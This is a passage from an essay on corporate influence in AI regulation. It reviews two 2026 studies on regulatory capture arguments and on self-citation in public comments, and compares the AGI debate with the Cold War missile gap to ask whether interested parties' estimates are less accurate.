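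A former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying people to change their views. Palantir may have done this with Helberg. Every adviser can be sincere and the money still affects policy, because it determines which sincere people get a salary, a platform and invitations to Washington. Checking whether an advocate held his views before he had a financial tie helps in judging his motives, but it can't detect this effect.

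In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They counted 249 examples of what they call capture mechanisms, which range from lobbying to "hyping technologies". About half of the articles contained an argument they regard as a justification for capture. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and then appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race.

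These counts depend a lot on judgement. Two people coded each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they agreed on no mechanism until they discussed their answers. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't measure whether any of this changed a regulation. Their method also can't separate a sound warning about China from a cynical one, because both count as the same narrative. The study is good evidence that such arguments are common, but it doesn't show that they are false.

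In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organisations produced 55% of the self-citations, and 13 of these organisations were civil society groups.

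Businesses also cited less evidence of every kind. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This counts against the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical research. But a company's interest matters most when its comment cites few sources, because readers then have to rely on the company's word.

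Tran and colleagues didn't record which policies the comments supported or whether agencies followed them. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as private meetings and testimony to Congress.

### The missile gap

The American panic over Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 resembles the AGI debate more than a drug trial does. Officials had to guess the size of a rival's secret programme, and American companies stood to gain from a high guess.

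In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Gaither Committee warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets might soon be ahead. It wanted to raise the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. The following year, US intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force came to argue for higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the CIA's, and the Army and Navy for lower ones. By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still higher than the actual number.

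The Air Force gained a larger missile force, and Convair, Martin and Boeing gained contracts to build it. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, gave Senator Stuart Symington higher figures for Soviet missiles than the CIA's, and Symington accused the administration of understating the threat. John F. Kennedy gained politically by making the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

The services' estimates matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was also badly wrong. It had photographs of only part of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about mass production. Historians therefore tend to see honest error as well as self-interest in the estimates.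 They still disagree about how much Kennedy knew when he kept citing the gap after campaign briefings that should have made him doubt it.

The Army and Navy had a financial interest in low estimates, and their estimates were the closest to the truth. A reader who ignored every interested party would have been left with the CIA's less accurate estimate.

In February 1961, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of Boeing's Minutemen.
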